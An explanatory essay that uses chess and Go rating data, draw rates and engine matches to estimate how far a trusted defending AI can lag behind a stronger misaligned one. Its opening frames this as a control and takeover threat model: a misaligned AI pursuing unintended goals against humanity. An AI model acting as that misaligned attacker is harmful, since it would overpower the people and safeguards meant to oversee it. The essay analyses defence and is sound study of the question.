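# Skill gaps and win rates in chess and Go as evidence on how far a defending AI can lag behind a stronger one

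## What chess and Go are being asked to show

A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. One proposed protection is a second AI that people have good reason to trust, which watches for attacks and counters them. The trusted AI may well be the weaker one. One possible cause is the "alignment tax", the performance or time that developers give up to make a system safe. A less careful developer does not make this sacrifice. *Why can't we just use a friendly AI to stop bad AIs?*, a page of introductory answers about AI safety, lists the size of this tax among the things that decide whether the plan can work. The question is how large a capability lag (the distance by which one AI system trails another) a defending AI can have and still stop the stronger one's attacks.

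The strictest answer is that a defending AI can lag by almost nothing. *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* argues that to hold off misaligned systems indefinitely, without itself harming humanity's prospects, an AI needs broadly all the capabilities of the systems it faces. This means that, given the same resources, it must be able to do all the damage they could do. The thesis specifies which abilities the defender needs, but not how well it must exercise each of them. *The polarity problem* treats the lag as a variable. Its models have three central parameters: how long an AI attacker takes to develop an attack, how long the defender takes to develop a defence, and how far behind the attacker the defender is in time. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* concludes that the balance between attack and defence remains uncertain, so a grave threat could persist even after researchers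 had learned to align AI systems. These arguments have little data to support them, since nobody has yet observed an AI protecting a society from a much stronger one.

Chess and Go both have long records of games between opponents of unequal and measured strength. The results leave little to interpret, since a win counts 1 point, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. Each player has an Elo rating, a number set so that the difference between two ratings predicts the average score. Researchers can also have an engine, a computer program that plays the game, play thousands more games with half the thinking time or without its queen, which are experiments nobody could run on a real conflict.

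People draw two opposite lessons from this record. According to one, the stronger player nearly always wins. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared humanity fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and argued that there is little point in going through the amateur's plans, because the amateur should expect to lose with any of them. In *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, an essay that discusses this comparison, an amateur rated about 1100 works out what the ratings predict: one win in 500 against a master rated 2200, and one in 1.3 million against the engine Stockfish 14. (The amateur goes on to dispute Miles's conclusion, on the ground that extra pieces can make up for missing skill, and suggests that a less intelligent but more controllable AI might beat a much more intelligent rogue one.)

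According to the other lesson, both sides draw once they are past some level of skill, however large the gap between them. Readers raised this possibility in the comments on the same essay, and one mentioned a belief that the best engines are already nearly good enough to draw against God. If conflicts between AI systems worked like that, a defender would only have to reach the threshold, and any further progress by the attacker would be harmless. The developers of Stockfish, the best chess engine, report that top engines draw close to 100% of their games from balanced starting positions. But that figure is for opponents of similar strength, so it does not by itself show that a large gap would make no difference. Several commenters were also not reassured, because they thought that chess is tiny compared with the real world, where even a small advantage in intelligence might be decisive.

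### Perfect play

Whether draws can hide a skill gap depends partly on a mathematical fact about games like chess and Go. In these games, as in noughts and crosses, two players take turns, both see the whole position ("perfect information"), chance plays no part, and the game has to end at some point. *The fundamental theorem of finite games* (Hamkins, 2025) states that in every such game, either one player has a winning strategy or both players have drawing strategies. A strategy here is a complete method that gives a move for every possible reply.

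Hamkins points out that "chess is a draw" could mean only that neither side can force a win, or it could mean that each side has a method that guarantees at least a draw against any play. The theorem makes these equivalent. The guarantee is what matters most to a defender, because it holds however strong the opponent is.

*Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) sets out the proof, which works backwards from the end of the game. Every finished position is labelled with its result, and each earlier position is then labelled using the positions one move later. A position is a win for the player to move if some move reaches a position that is a win for that player, a draw if no move does but at least one reaches a draw, and a loss if every move leads to a win for the opponent. In symbols, if v(p) is the first player's points from position p and q runs over the positions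 one move later, then v(p) is the largest v(q) when the first player is to move and the smallest v(q) when the second player is. Repeating this step eventually labels the starting position, and that label is the game's fixed result.

In noughts and crosses the label is a draw. Suppose X opens in the top left corner. O has eight replies, and only the centre keeps the draw. If O instead takes the top middle square, X takes the centre and threatens to complete the diagonal, so O has to block in the bottom right corner. X then takes the middle square of the left column, which threatens both that column and the middle row, and O can block only one. O's first reply was therefore the losing mistake, although nothing on the board looked wrong at the time.

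Perfect play never worsens the result the player could have forced. O's move to the top middle square was not perfect, since it turned a draw into a loss. All nine of X's possible opening moves are perfect, because the game is still a draw after each of them. But a corner opening leaves O only one reply out of eight that keeps the draw, while an opening in the centre or on an edge leaves four. The corner is therefore the best opening against a careless opponent. The definition of perfect play doesn't capture this advantage, because it ignores how likely the opponent is to make a mistake.

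In noughts and crosses, a child who has learned the safe replies can draw with anyone. One commenter on the chess essay extended this to AIXI, a theoretical reasoner with unlimited computing power, provided that the contest stays on the board. The commenter explained that the game has so few positions and moves that extra skill stops helping above a rather low threshold. If the fixed result in chess is a draw, some such threshold must exist there too, since a perfect player could not lose to any opponent. The theorem doesn't establish how high that threshold is, or how far short of perfection a player can fall and still draw in practice. If the fixed result is a win for one side, as it must be in Go under the usual scoring, which rules out ties, no level of skill can protect the other side against perfect play.

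### Which games have proofs

To solve a game is to prove what its fixed result is. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, distinguishes three grades of solution:

- An ultra-weak solution establishes the result from the starting position but supplies no method for achieving it.
- A weak solution adds a strategy by which each side can get that result from the starting position, using a reasonable amount of computing.
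- A strong solution gives the outcome for every position that can arise.

An ultra-weak solution would be of little use to a defender, who would know that a sound defence exists without knowing what it is.

A weak solution of checkers (draughts), published in 2007, showed that the game is a draw. *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (2013) reports that the proof took hundreds of computers working in parallel for over a decade. The 2013 paper also proves that chess on a five-by-five board is a draw, and its proof is short enough for a person to check by hand. Stockfish, adapted to play this smaller game, evaluated some positions wrongly, so a very strong engine can misjudge positions even in a game simple enough to solve.

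Takizawa found that Othello is also a draw. The game has roughly 10^28 possible positions and 10^58 possible games, but the search covered only a small part of them because it could skip any line that would not change the answer. The finished program never loses. It looks up its moves in a table of results while more than 36 squares are empty, then hands over to an existing Othello engine that can calculate the rest exactly. Othello engines had long been stronger than any human but were still not perfect, and Takizawa observes that the superhuman programs for chess and Go are not perfect either.

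Nobody has yet published a proof for chess, and the 2015 textbook lists its result as unknown. In June 2026, Romano (2026), in *How to program a never-losing chess engine*, described an algorithm that would determine whether a never-losing strategy exists, but warned that it might not find one quickly. That September, Elon Musk wrote on X that chess "will be fully solved one day" and Chess.com answered "skill issue", as Landymore (2026) reported in *Elon Musk Is Insisting He Knows More About Chess Than Chess.com*. 瓦砾村夫 (2026), in *国际象棋网站实习生在线霸凌马斯克，百万网友围观*, also covered the exchange and stated that computers have solved checkers but not chess.

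Chess.com argued in that quarrel that solving chess would mean going through every possible game, and that there are about 40 orders of magnitude more games than atoms in the observable universe. This is a bad argument, because Takizawa solved Othello without going through all 10^58 of its possible games. The number of positions is a better guide to the difficulty. Musk put the number of legal chess positions about 40 orders of magnitude below the number of atoms, which is roughly 10^40 on the usual estimate of 10^80 atoms. That would still be a trillion times as many positions as Othello has.

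Most experts nonetheless believe that chess is a draw with perfect play. Players have broadly agreed since at least 1889 that White's advantage from moving first is real but too small to force a win, and the share of draws rises as play improves. Top engines draw nearly all their games against each other, which fits this view but doesn't prove it, since both engines might be missing the same winning idea. Still, it would be quite surprising by now if one side turned out to have a forced win.

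### Rating points, computing power and development time

There are at least three ways to measure how far a defender lags behind an attacker. The first is in rating points, which the games literature uses for nearly everything. The second is in computing power, as when the defender has a tenth of the attacker's. The third is in development time, as when the defender has today what the attacker had eight months ago. *The polarity problem* uses development time. A given number of months does not always correspond to the same number of rating points or doublings of computing power.

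The Stockfish developers caution that a rating difference depends on the thinking time, the starting positions and the pool of opponents, and that ratings from different pools are hard to compare.

The best evidence on conversion comes from *Could a modern chess engine on a Pentium have defeated Kasparov* (Carlini, 2026), which separates thirty years of improvement in hardware from the improvement in chess programs over the same period. Carlini used Crafty, a competitive engine from 1996, and Stockfish, a modern engine that he adapted to run on the older of two machines. That machine was a desktop with a 200 MHz Pentium Pro, and the newer one had a modern Ryzen 7. The estimated ratings were as follows.

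| Program | Machine | 1 second per move | 10 seconds per move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crafty, 1996 version | Pentium Pro | 1999 ± 90 | 2383 ± 77 |
| Crafty, 1996 version | Ryzen 7 | 2614 ± 97 | not given |
| Crafty with modern methods | Pentium Pro | 2718 ± 34 | 2974 ± 74 |
| Stockfish, tuned for the Pentium | Pentium Pro | 2846 ± 35 | 3109 ± 79 |

At one second per move, thirty years of better hardware added 615 rating points to the old program. Thirty years of better programming added 719 points on the old hardware, or 847 if the comparison is with Stockfish. So even within one game, the rating gap from being thirty years behind depends on whether the weaker side lacks the newer hardware or the newer programming.

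The number of rating points gained from extra computing also varies. Ten times the thinking time added 384 points to the 1996 version of Crafty and 263 to the adapted Stockfish, though given the error margins, this difference could be noise. Going from 10 seconds to 30 gave Stockfish only about 70 more points, and Carlini assumed that the returns would keep diminishing at longer times.

Carlini then played a 100-game match between the modern engine on the 1996 computer and the 1996 engine on modern hardware, so each side was three decades behind in either hardware or software. The modern engine won 78 games, drew 17 and lost 5. Anyone who compared only computing power would have picked the wrong winner.

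Some of the gain that the match counts as better programming comes from modern computing power used before the game. The modern methods that Carlini added to Crafty include a small neural network that evaluates positions. Such a network runs well enough on an old processor, but someone has to train it first, and the Stockfish developers train theirs on graphics processors far more powerful than anything a chess programmer had in 1996.

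## How a rating gap becomes an expected score

The Elo formula is used both to calculate ratings from game results and to predict results from ratings. It is based on a simple model of what it means for one player to be stronger than another.

### From strengths to ratings

The Bradley-Terry model gives each player one positive number, a strength, and takes the odds of one player beating another to be the ratio of their strengths. If A has strength S_A and B has strength S_B, then

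P(A beats B) = S_A / (S_A + S_B)

A player who wins three games out of four against an opponent has three times the opponent's strength. Wise (2021), in *Elo Ratings for Large Tournaments of Software Agents in Asymmetric Games*, stresses that this is true by definition, because strength means whatever raises the odds of success. If each player in a line beats the one before 75% of the time, their strengths run 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on.

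These numbers soon become unwieldy, so the Elo system works with their logarithms. It writes strength as S = 10^(R/400), where R is the rating. Putting this into the first formula and dividing top and bottom by S_A gives

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is A's rating minus B's, and E is A's expected score, the average number of points per game. The ratio of strengths has become a difference between ratings, and every extra 400 points multiplies the odds by ten.

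Arpad Elo, the physics professor who devised the system, started from a different curve. Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, assumed that a player has good days and bad days, and that the quality of play follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) around the player's average. The standard deviation is 200 points, so about two-thirds of performances fall within 200 points of the average. The difference between two players' performances then has a standard deviation of 200 × √2, or about 283 points. The stronger player's expected score is the chance that this difference comes out in their favour:

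E = Φ(d/283)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point x standard deviations above its average.

Berg's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, in the magazine *Chance*, shows that the first formula also follows from players having good and bad days, provided that their performances have a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. Both versions assume that all players are equally erratic. Berg finds this restrictive, since strong players may well be steadier than weak ones.

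| Rating gap | Odds for the stronger player | Expected score, Bradley-Terry version | Expected score, normal-curve version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64.0% | 63.8% |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% | 92.1% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% | 99.8% |

The two versions give nearly the same expected score for gaps of up to 400 points. At 800 points, the weaker player is expected to score one point per 100 games under the Bradley-Terry version and about a quarter of a point under the normal curve. The International Chess Federation (FIDE, 2023) still uses the normal-curve table in its rating regulations, and the table rounds the favourite's expected score to 100% for any gap above 735 points. Elo knew that the normal curve was doubtful at the extremes, and conceded in his 1978 book that long series of measurements contain more large errors than a normal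 distribution predicts.

### Updating a rating

After a game, each player's rating moves in proportion to the surprise:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

K sets how quickly ratings change in response to results. FIDE generally uses 40 for newcomers, 20 for players under 2400 and 10 for players who have reached 2400.

Suppose a player rated 1800, with K = 20, beats an opponent rated 2000. The expected score was 0.24, so the winner gains 20 × (1 − 0.24) = 15.2 points. A draw would have added 5.2 points, and a loss would have taken away 4.8. If both ratings are right and the two never draw, the weaker player wins about 24 games in 100. Those wins add about 365 points and the 76 losses take away the same number, so on average the rating doesn't change. A player who does better than predicted rises in rating until the predictions match the results.

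This rule was meant for people who play a few games at a time. Wise shows what happens with the long matches that are normal for AI programs. Take a program rated 1250 that scores 65% over 400 games against an opponent also rated 1250. Its rating ought to end up near 1357. Applying the update once to the whole match, with a K of 116, puts it at 8210. (Wise's corrected rule, which calculates the expected score from the new rating instead of the old one, gives 1356.)

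### No zero and no natural unit

The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating would change no prediction. The size of a point is also arbitrary. If every rating were doubled and the 400 in the formula became 800, all the expected scores would stay the same. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) notes that, in general, game results determine ratings only up to a shift and a change of scale.

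The number 400 in the formula comes from chess convention. According to the University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), a set of course notes, the US Chess Federation already sorted its members into classes 200 points wide, and Elo wanted a gap of one class to correspond to a score of about 75%. With 400 in the formula, a 75% score takes a gap of 191 points, which was close enough to 200. Elo also kept 2000 as the level of a strong club player because chess players were used to it.

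A rating means something only within one pool of players, who have played each other directly or are linked by a chain of shared opponents. The amateur in *When do brains beat brawn in chess* had a rating of 1200 in blitz (very fast chess) on the website Lichess, 1600 in its slower rapid games, and an estimated 1100 on the FIDE scale. AlphaGo Zero's published rating of 5185 is 1600 points higher than Stockfish's, but the difference doesn't measure relative skill, because AlphaGo Zero plays Go and Stockfish plays chess. Similarly, a capability lag of 300 points between two AI systems would be meaningless without specifying what contest they had played, and against whom.

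### Wins, draws and losses

The Bradley-Terry model leaves no room for draws, because the two players' chances of winning add up to one. Chess gets around this by counting a draw as half a win, so that

expected score = chance of winning + ½ × chance of drawing

The expected score is the win rate plus half the draw rate, so it doesn't determine either one. An expected score of 0.6, which corresponds to a rating gap of 70 points, fits 60 wins and 40 losses in 100 games. It also fits 20 wins and 80 draws, in which case the stronger player never loses. A defender who only needs to avoid losing would hold out 40% of the time in the first case and 80% in the second, and you can't tell from the rating gap alone which case applies. *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians* (2026) observes that FIDE uses the phrase "expected score" without stating any model of the probabilities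 behind it.

*Predicting the Outcome of Chess Games*, a Lichess post that draws on ten years of games between players rated 2500 or more, gives an example in which White is rated 2600 and Black 2550. Moving first is worth about 35 points, so the effective gap is 85 points and White's expected score is 0.62. Players at this level draw often, and the post estimates a 52.8% chance of a draw for this pairing. A draw is worth half a point, so subtracting half of that chance, 26.4%, from White's expected score leaves a 35.6% chance that White wins. Black has the remaining 11.6% chance of winning. Reading 0.62 as White's chance of winning would overstate it by a factor of nearly two.

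The share of draws also depends on how good the players are, so models that predict draws must include the level of play as well as the gap. *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (Milvang, 2024) used 7.67 million FIDE-rated games from January 2016 to April 2023. Draws made up 22% of games when the two ratings averaged 1800 and 40% when they averaged 2400. Among the engines that Berg studied, the draw rate between opponents of equal rating ranged from 46% to 84%. The expected score in all those pairings is 0.5, give or take the advantage of moving first, but each side loses about 27% of its games at a draw rate of 46% and about 8% at a draw rate of 84%.

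### How well the formula fits real games

The Elo system assumes that players' true chances follow their ratings, but this is not guaranteed. *Score-Driven Rating System for Sports* (2026) calls the assumption crucial and points out that it can be tested against results.

In 2015, Milvang tested FIDE's table against 53,305 tournaments played between 2010 and 2014 and reported that the outcomes did not follow it. Jeff Sonas, a statistician who advises FIDE, measured the error in *Compression and Calculation Improvements* (2024) by comparing predicted and actual scores across five years of FIDE-rated games at standard time limits. Favourites with a 200-point advantage should have scored 76% but scored 68%. With a 500-point advantage, they scored about 85% instead of 96%, so the underdogs took almost four times as many points as predicted. Players rated about 1000 scored 19% against opponents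 rated about 1400, instead of the predicted 8%.

Sonas concluded that the ratings were too spread out. Players rated between 1500 and 1700 did worse than predicted against weaker opponents but better than predicted against stronger ones, so they were not simply overrated or underrated. Between ratings of 1000 and 2000, the real difference in performance was only about 60% of the rating difference. The formula predicts a 68% score for a gap of about 130 points, so the favourites rated 200 points higher scored 68% mostly because they were less far ahead in strength than their ratings implied.

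Sonas traced the problem mainly to newcomers. In 2010–2013, 46% of new players got a first rating between 1600 and 1899. In later years the most common first ratings were between 1000 and 1199, and these were on average too low. The newcomers, many of them children who were also improving fast, took points from established players, who became slightly underrated and took points from their own opponents in turn. Ratings fell, and because the decline began at the bottom of the list, the gaps between high and low ratings widened.

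In March 2024 FIDE compressed its ratings. Everyone rated 2000 or below got a one-time correction:

new rating = 0.6 × old rating + 800

A player rated 1000 went up to 1400, and a player rated 1500 went up to 1700. FIDE also raised the minimum rating to 1400, and it now adds two imaginary draws against 1800-rated opponents to a player's results when calculating a first rating. Sonas's simulations suggested that the full compression would remove about two-thirds of the error.

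The evidence since then is encouraging but mixed. The University at Buffalo notes compare ratings with the share of a player's moves that match an engine's first choice, which measures skill without looking at results. The relationship was curved before the compression, but in games from July to December 2024 it was almost exactly a straight line, as one would hope if a rating point means the same at every level. The relationship between ratings and a second measure, how much worse a player's moves were than the engine's, still curves below 1800. In *FIDE Ratings Revisited*, vladchess (2025) found that the average rating was still falling by about one point a month between March 2024 and June 2025.

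The formula is more accurate for strong players. *Should These Quantities Be Linear* (2023) points out that in Sonas's figures for 2008–2012, every shortfall of more than three percentage points involved at least one player rated under 2000. The human half of Berg's study uses about 2.1 million tournament games played after 1990 between people rated at least 2000. On average, White scored 0.041 points per game more than expected, which is the advantage of moving first and corresponds to 35 rating points.

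Berg then fitted a regression to see how the error changes with the rating gap. Among humans, underdogs did somewhat better than the formula predicts. Berg's example is a player rated 2400 who has White against Magnus Carlsen, then rated 2872. The formula gives the underdog an expected score of about 6%. The regression adds 0.09, for a total of about 15%, as though the underdog were rated 2573. (Berg warns that the estimate may be less accurate for a player as exceptional as Carlsen.)

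The other half of the study covers nearly 100,000 games between engines rated from 2901 to 3496, with 88 programs in more than 700 versions. White's advantage was about the same, at 39 points, but the rating gap had the opposite effect. A 3400-rated engine with White against a 3200-rated one played as if it were rated 119 points higher, and only about a third of that comes from moving first. This raises its expected score from 76% to about 86%, so the weaker engine did worse than its rating predicted.

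Berg doesn't explain the reversal. Ratings that are too spread out could explain the human result, but they would push the engine result in the same direction, so the engine result must have another cause. The engine games are probably the closer comparison for AI defenders, and they suggest that the standard formula, if anything, overestimates the weaker side's score, at least for gaps of a few hundred points.

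Even a formula fitted to one set of games may not fit another. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026), which analyses millions of Lichess games, found that the score produced by a given gap changes with the players' level and with the time they have to think. It therefore fitted its own curve to the results instead of using Elo's. In FIDE games, Sonas found that favourites with a 500-point advantage scored about 85% at standard time limits but 82% in blitz.

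### Gaps too large to test

Games between very unequal players are rare, and we can learn little from them about the exact size of the gap. Elo noted that a 100% score doesn't determine a rating difference, because an infinite range of gaps is consistent with it. A player who wins 100 games out of 100 has shown, at the usual 95% confidence level, a lead of at least about 600 points, but the real lead could be 700 or 3000. FIDE's table for converting scores into gaps lists 800 for a perfect score.

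Where data do exist, the table overstates the favourite's expected score. *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* (Friedel, 2025) quotes Sonas's count of only 199 games in 15 months between players rated 2600–2799 and opponents below 2000. The table gives the favourites 98% to 100% at such gaps, which implies at most four points for the underdogs, but they scored seven. For most players FIDE doesn't use this part of the table, because it treats any gap above 400 points as exactly 400, which caps the expected score at 92%. Since October 2025 the cap no longer applies to players rated above 2650, who had been able to gain rating points by beating much weaker opponents.

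The estimate that an 1100-rated amateur would beat Stockfish 14 once in 1.3 million games comes from putting Stockfish's rating of 3549 into the formula. The gap is 2449 points, and 10^(2449/400) is about 1.3 million. This is far beyond the gaps of up to 400 points for which the formula and Elo's normal curve agree to within about one percentage point. For the same two players, the normal curve gives roughly one in 400 quadrillion. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 300 billion, and no one could play enough games to show which is closer to the truth.

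A gap of 2449 points is the sum of many smaller gaps, between amateurs and experts, experts and masters, masters and engines, and older engines and newer ones. It isn't measured by having amateurs play Stockfish millions of times. Adding the smaller gaps is valid only if the odds multiply along the chain. If A beats B three times for every loss, and B does the same to C, then A must beat C nine times for every loss. The Bradley-Terry model makes this true by definition, since S_A/S_C is S_A/S_B multiplied by S_B/S_C. Real players may not fit this pattern, and sometimes C even wins more often than A when they play each other.

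Small errors also multiply over a large rating gap. The gap between the amateur and Stockfish is about twelve steps of 200 points, and the Elo formula expects the stronger side to score 76% at each step. If the stronger side scored 68% instead, as Sonas found for FIDE players, the amateur's chance would be about one in 10,000. This is only an illustration, because ratings were spread too far apart mostly below 2000. But the 2024 compression would have turned a FIDE rating of 1100 into 1460, which alone would change the estimate from one in 1.3 million to about one in 170,000, with no change in how well anyone plays.

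The amateur would still lose nearly every game, but the ratings can't give a reliable probability for the rare exception. The amateur called such estimates crude for very large differences in skill, and guessed that the true chance was much lower than one in 1.3 million, roughly equal to the chance of stumbling on a bug in Stockfish's code. If that is right, the chance depends on how reliable the software is, and adding another few hundred points to Stockfish's rating wouldn't change it.

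## Why the best chess engines draw almost every game

Stockfish beats an amateur almost every time, but it rarely beats an engine of about its own strength from the normal starting position. In chess, a player can be ahead and still have no way to win. Winning requires checkmate, an attack the enemy king cannot escape, and this usually takes a large advantage. A king and bishop can't checkmate a lone king, for example, so that game is a draw even though one player is a bishop ahead. The game is also a draw if the player to move has no legal move and isn't in check (stalemate), however many pieces the other side has.

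The drawing margin is how large an advantage must be before a player can turn it into a win. Two games in Edwards's *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) illustrate it. Jon Edwards is a former world champion of correspondence chess, in which players can take days over a move and may consult engines. In one game, engines of the time favoured a line that would have left Edwards a pawn ahead. But each side would have kept a queen and a bishop, with the bishops on opposite colours, and the opponent could have drawn by blockading the dark squares, which Edwards's bishop could never attack. Edwards chose a different move, which led to an ending with rooks, and won. In the other game, from a world championship final, Edwards had a promising plan that needed more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. The rules allow a draw after 50 such moves, so Edwards had to try something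 else, and the game was drawn.

If chess is a draw with perfect play, as most experts believe, a player can reach a winning position only if the opponent makes a mistake. Small inaccuracies may leave the position a draw, but they tend to reduce the number of moves that preserve it, and after several of them the next one can lose. Weak players make so many errors that one side soon gets a winning position, while strong engines usually make too few for either side's advantage to become large enough to win.

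### A rating formula with a margin

In the Bradley-Terry model, any lead at all wins the game. In 1967 the statisticians P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper published a version in which a player has to be ahead by more than a threshold, and anything less is a draw. Let d be the underlying rating gap and m the margin, both in rating points. For the stronger player,

P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^((m − d)/400))

P(loss) = 1 / (1 + 10^((m + d)/400))

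and the remaining games are draws. If m is zero there are no draws, and the first line becomes the ordinary Elo formula.

Suppose the margin m is 800 points and the underlying gap d is 200. The stronger player's chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10^1.5), or about 3.1%, and their chance of losing is 1/(1 + 10^2.5), or about 0.3%. The other 96.6% of games are draws. The stronger player's expected score is 0.031 + 0.483 = 0.514, which corresponds to a gap of only 10 points in a plain Elo calculation. In the next table, the underlying gap stays at 200 points and only the margin changes.

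| Margin m | Stronger player wins | Draws | Weaker player wins | Gap shown by plain Elo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 76.0% | 0% | 24.0% | 200 |
| 200 | 50.0% | 40.9% | 9.1% | 151 |
| 400 | 24.0% | 72.9% | 3.1% | 74 |
| 600 | 9.1% | 89.9% | 1.0% | 28 |
| 800 | 3.1% | 96.6% | 0.3% | 10 |

Although the rules of chess stay the same, m grows as players improve because it measures the margin relative to the random swings of a typical game, and better players have smaller swings. Suppose both players halve the size of all their errors. The difference between their average errors halves, and so do the swings, so d stays at 200. The margin on the board doesn't change, but it is now twice as large relative to the swings, so m doubles. If m goes from 400 to 800, the stronger player's share of wins falls from 24% to 3%, even though that player's errors are still smaller than the opponent's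 by the same proportion.

The rating program BayesElo uses this model. Coulom, in *Bayesian Elo Rating*, fitted its default settings, including a margin of about 97 points, to 29,610 engine games. Edmund, in the computer-chess forum post *Advantage for White; Bayeselo (to Rémi Coulom)*, applied the model's formulas to 394,860 games from a larger database. Another forum member, Adam Hair, refitted the margin to that database and got 137. Between equal players, margins of 97 and 137 give draw rates of about 27% and 38%. A margin of 800 gives 98%, so it describes much better play than was typical in either collection.

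The model is only an approximation. Laskos reported in *Empirically 1 win + 1 loss ~ 2 draws* that engine results rule it out and instead fit Davidson's formula, in which the ratio of wins to losses depends only on the rating gap. For a 200-point gap and the same 96.6% of draws, Davidson's formula predicts that the stronger player wins about 2.6% of games and loses 0.8%. Plain Elo would then show a gap of 6 points instead of 10, so most of the 200-point gap does not appear in plain Elo under either formula.

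Muller, in *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, warned that rating gaps may shrink at high levels merely because draws become more common. In the same discussion, Hair gave results that show this effect in an engine called Gaviota, which played against itself with one side examining twice as many positions per move. The rating gap fell by about a third, from 194 points at 2,000 positions against 4,000 to 124 points at 128,000 against 256,000. With draws left out, it fell only from 265 to 245.

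### How often top engines draw

The Stockfish developers use a curve of the same shape to convert the engine's evaluation of a position into a chance of winning. Stockfish's scale used to count in pawns, but an advantage of 1.0 now means a 50% chance of beating an equally strong opponent. NCM's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026), a page on a site that tests new versions of the engine, gives the fit from 1 September 2026. In simplified form it is

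P(win) = 1 / (1 + e^((1 − x)/0.2))

where x is the advantage. In a level position (x = 0), each side wins about 0.7% of the time and the other 98.7% of games are draws. An advantage of 0.5 wins only about 8% of games, while an advantage of 1.5 wins about 92%. So the drawing margin is fairly sharp. Most of the change from a nearly certain draw to a nearly certain win happens between 0.5 and 1.5. In the Rao-Kupper formula, a 98.7% draw rate between equals corresponds to a margin of about 870 points, so the worked example with m = 800 is realistic for engines at this level.

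The 98.7% is the model's estimate of the draw rate from positions that Stockfish scores as exactly level when 58 of the original 78 points of material remain (a pawn counts 1 and a queen 9), not the share of all games that ended in draws. The developers fitted the model to 109 million positions from 2.05 million games between versions of Stockfish with nearly equal ratings. The games started from openings that favour one side, and only about half of the positions came from games that ended in a draw. The games were probably quick, since Stockfish's *Tweak and update the WDL model*, which describes an earlier version of the model, used only games with 60 seconds per player plus 0.6 seconds per move.

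In an informal 2025 test, *Stockfish plays practically perfect chess from 120 + 1.2*, Uski ran 100-game matches from the normal starting position between Stockfish 17.1 and a development version, with one processor core each and no opening book. When each engine had 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move, 98% of the games were draws. With twice that time, all 100 games were draws, though that result is still compatible with a true rate of about 3% decisive games.

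More thinking time raises the draw rate for other programs too. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020) covers games that DeepMind's self-taught program played against itself under the normal rules of chess and nine variants. Under each set of rules, AlphaZero played 10,000 games at one second per move and 1,000 at one minute per move, with each side's first ten moves varied so that the games would differ. The share of draws was higher at the longer time limit under all ten sets of rules. Under the normal rules, White's average score also fell from 51.8% to 50.8%, so White lost more than half of the advantage of moving first.

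One of the variants makes stalemate a win for the side that forces it, which directly narrows the drawing margin. *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero*, a later article on the same experiment, reports only 2.4% fewer draws at one second per move and 0.8% fewer at one minute. Many players had expected the rule to make top-level chess much more decisive. Presumably, good defenders seldom get into positions so bad that only stalemate would save them.

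### Correspondence chess

Correspondence games have the longest thinking times. Players can run engines for days on a single position, look up every earlier game with the same opening, and use databases that give the exact result of any position with seven or fewer pieces. CCLA, an American correspondence chess league, lists the results of the first 32 world championship finals, and reports from the international federation cover the two finals since.

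| Final | Years | Draws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 22 of 85 (26%) |
| 10th | 1978–1984 | 52 of 120 (43%) |
| 20th | 2004–2011 | 71 of 105 (68%) |
| 25th | 2009–2013 | 90 of 120 (75%) |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 127 of 136 (93%) |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 126 of 136 (93%) |
| 34th | 2024– | all games finished by August 2026 |

Most of the few remaining wins have had little to do with the quality of play. In the 32nd final, 17 of the 136 games were decisive, but one player lost 13 of them. According to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), this player seems to have forfeited nearly every game, often in good positions. Edwards won the title with two wins, one against that player and one after an opponent made a clerical error in registering a move. Apart from such cases, The Spectator counted only one win in the event. Edwards spent thousands of hours trying to win another game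 but failed.

All ten decisive games in the 33rd final resulted from the sudden death of one player, the former champion Aleksandr Dronov (Tani 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). Ten others drew every game except the one against Dronov and shared the title. The 34th final began in December 2024 with 15 players, so it has 105 games. By late August 2026, 54% of them had finished, "unfortunately all in draws" (Tani 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*).

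This is strong evidence that careful players using engines draw against each other. It is weaker evidence about large gaps in strength, because every finalist had to qualify and can use much the same software. The finalists differ in hardware, effort and skill at guiding the analysis, and these differences used to decide games. Edwards describes beating strong opponents before about 2020 by finding ideas that the engines of the time had missed.

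### The weaker side's own level

In most of these games the two sides were about equally good. But Muller suggested that a player who plays above a certain standard may be able to draw no matter how much better the opponent is. Hair agreed, because in the rating lists the draw rate between two engines depends much more on their average strength than on the gap between them.

In its first published match, in 2017, AlphaZero beat Stockfish by 64 points to 36, but most of the games were draws. chess24 gives the tally as 28 wins to 0, which leaves 72 draws. *truth from zero* (2017) adds that Stockfish drew exactly half of its games with Black, so it must have lost 25 games with Black and only 3 with White. Critics thought the conditions were unfair to Stockfish, which had little memory for storing its calculations, no opening book and a fixed minute for every move. If they were right, Stockfish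 drew those 72 games while playing below its usual strength.

Matches between an engine and a copy of itself with more time provide a cleaner comparison. *Pre-release study about draw rates and diminishing returns* (Schröder, 2021) describes a match in which Stockfish 14 had five minutes plus five seconds per move and its copy had an hour plus a minute per move. The first 12 games were all draws, and after 23 games the copy with 12 times as much time had won once. In a similar match, another top engine, Dragon 2.5, lost three of eight games to the copy with more time, but Schröder appears to have started those games from gambits, openings in which one side gives up material early. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who works on Dragon, said the result would depend largely on the choice of opening. He predicted that almost all games would be drawn from positions the engine rates as about even, but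 that the side with more time would win many games if it started half a pawn ahead.

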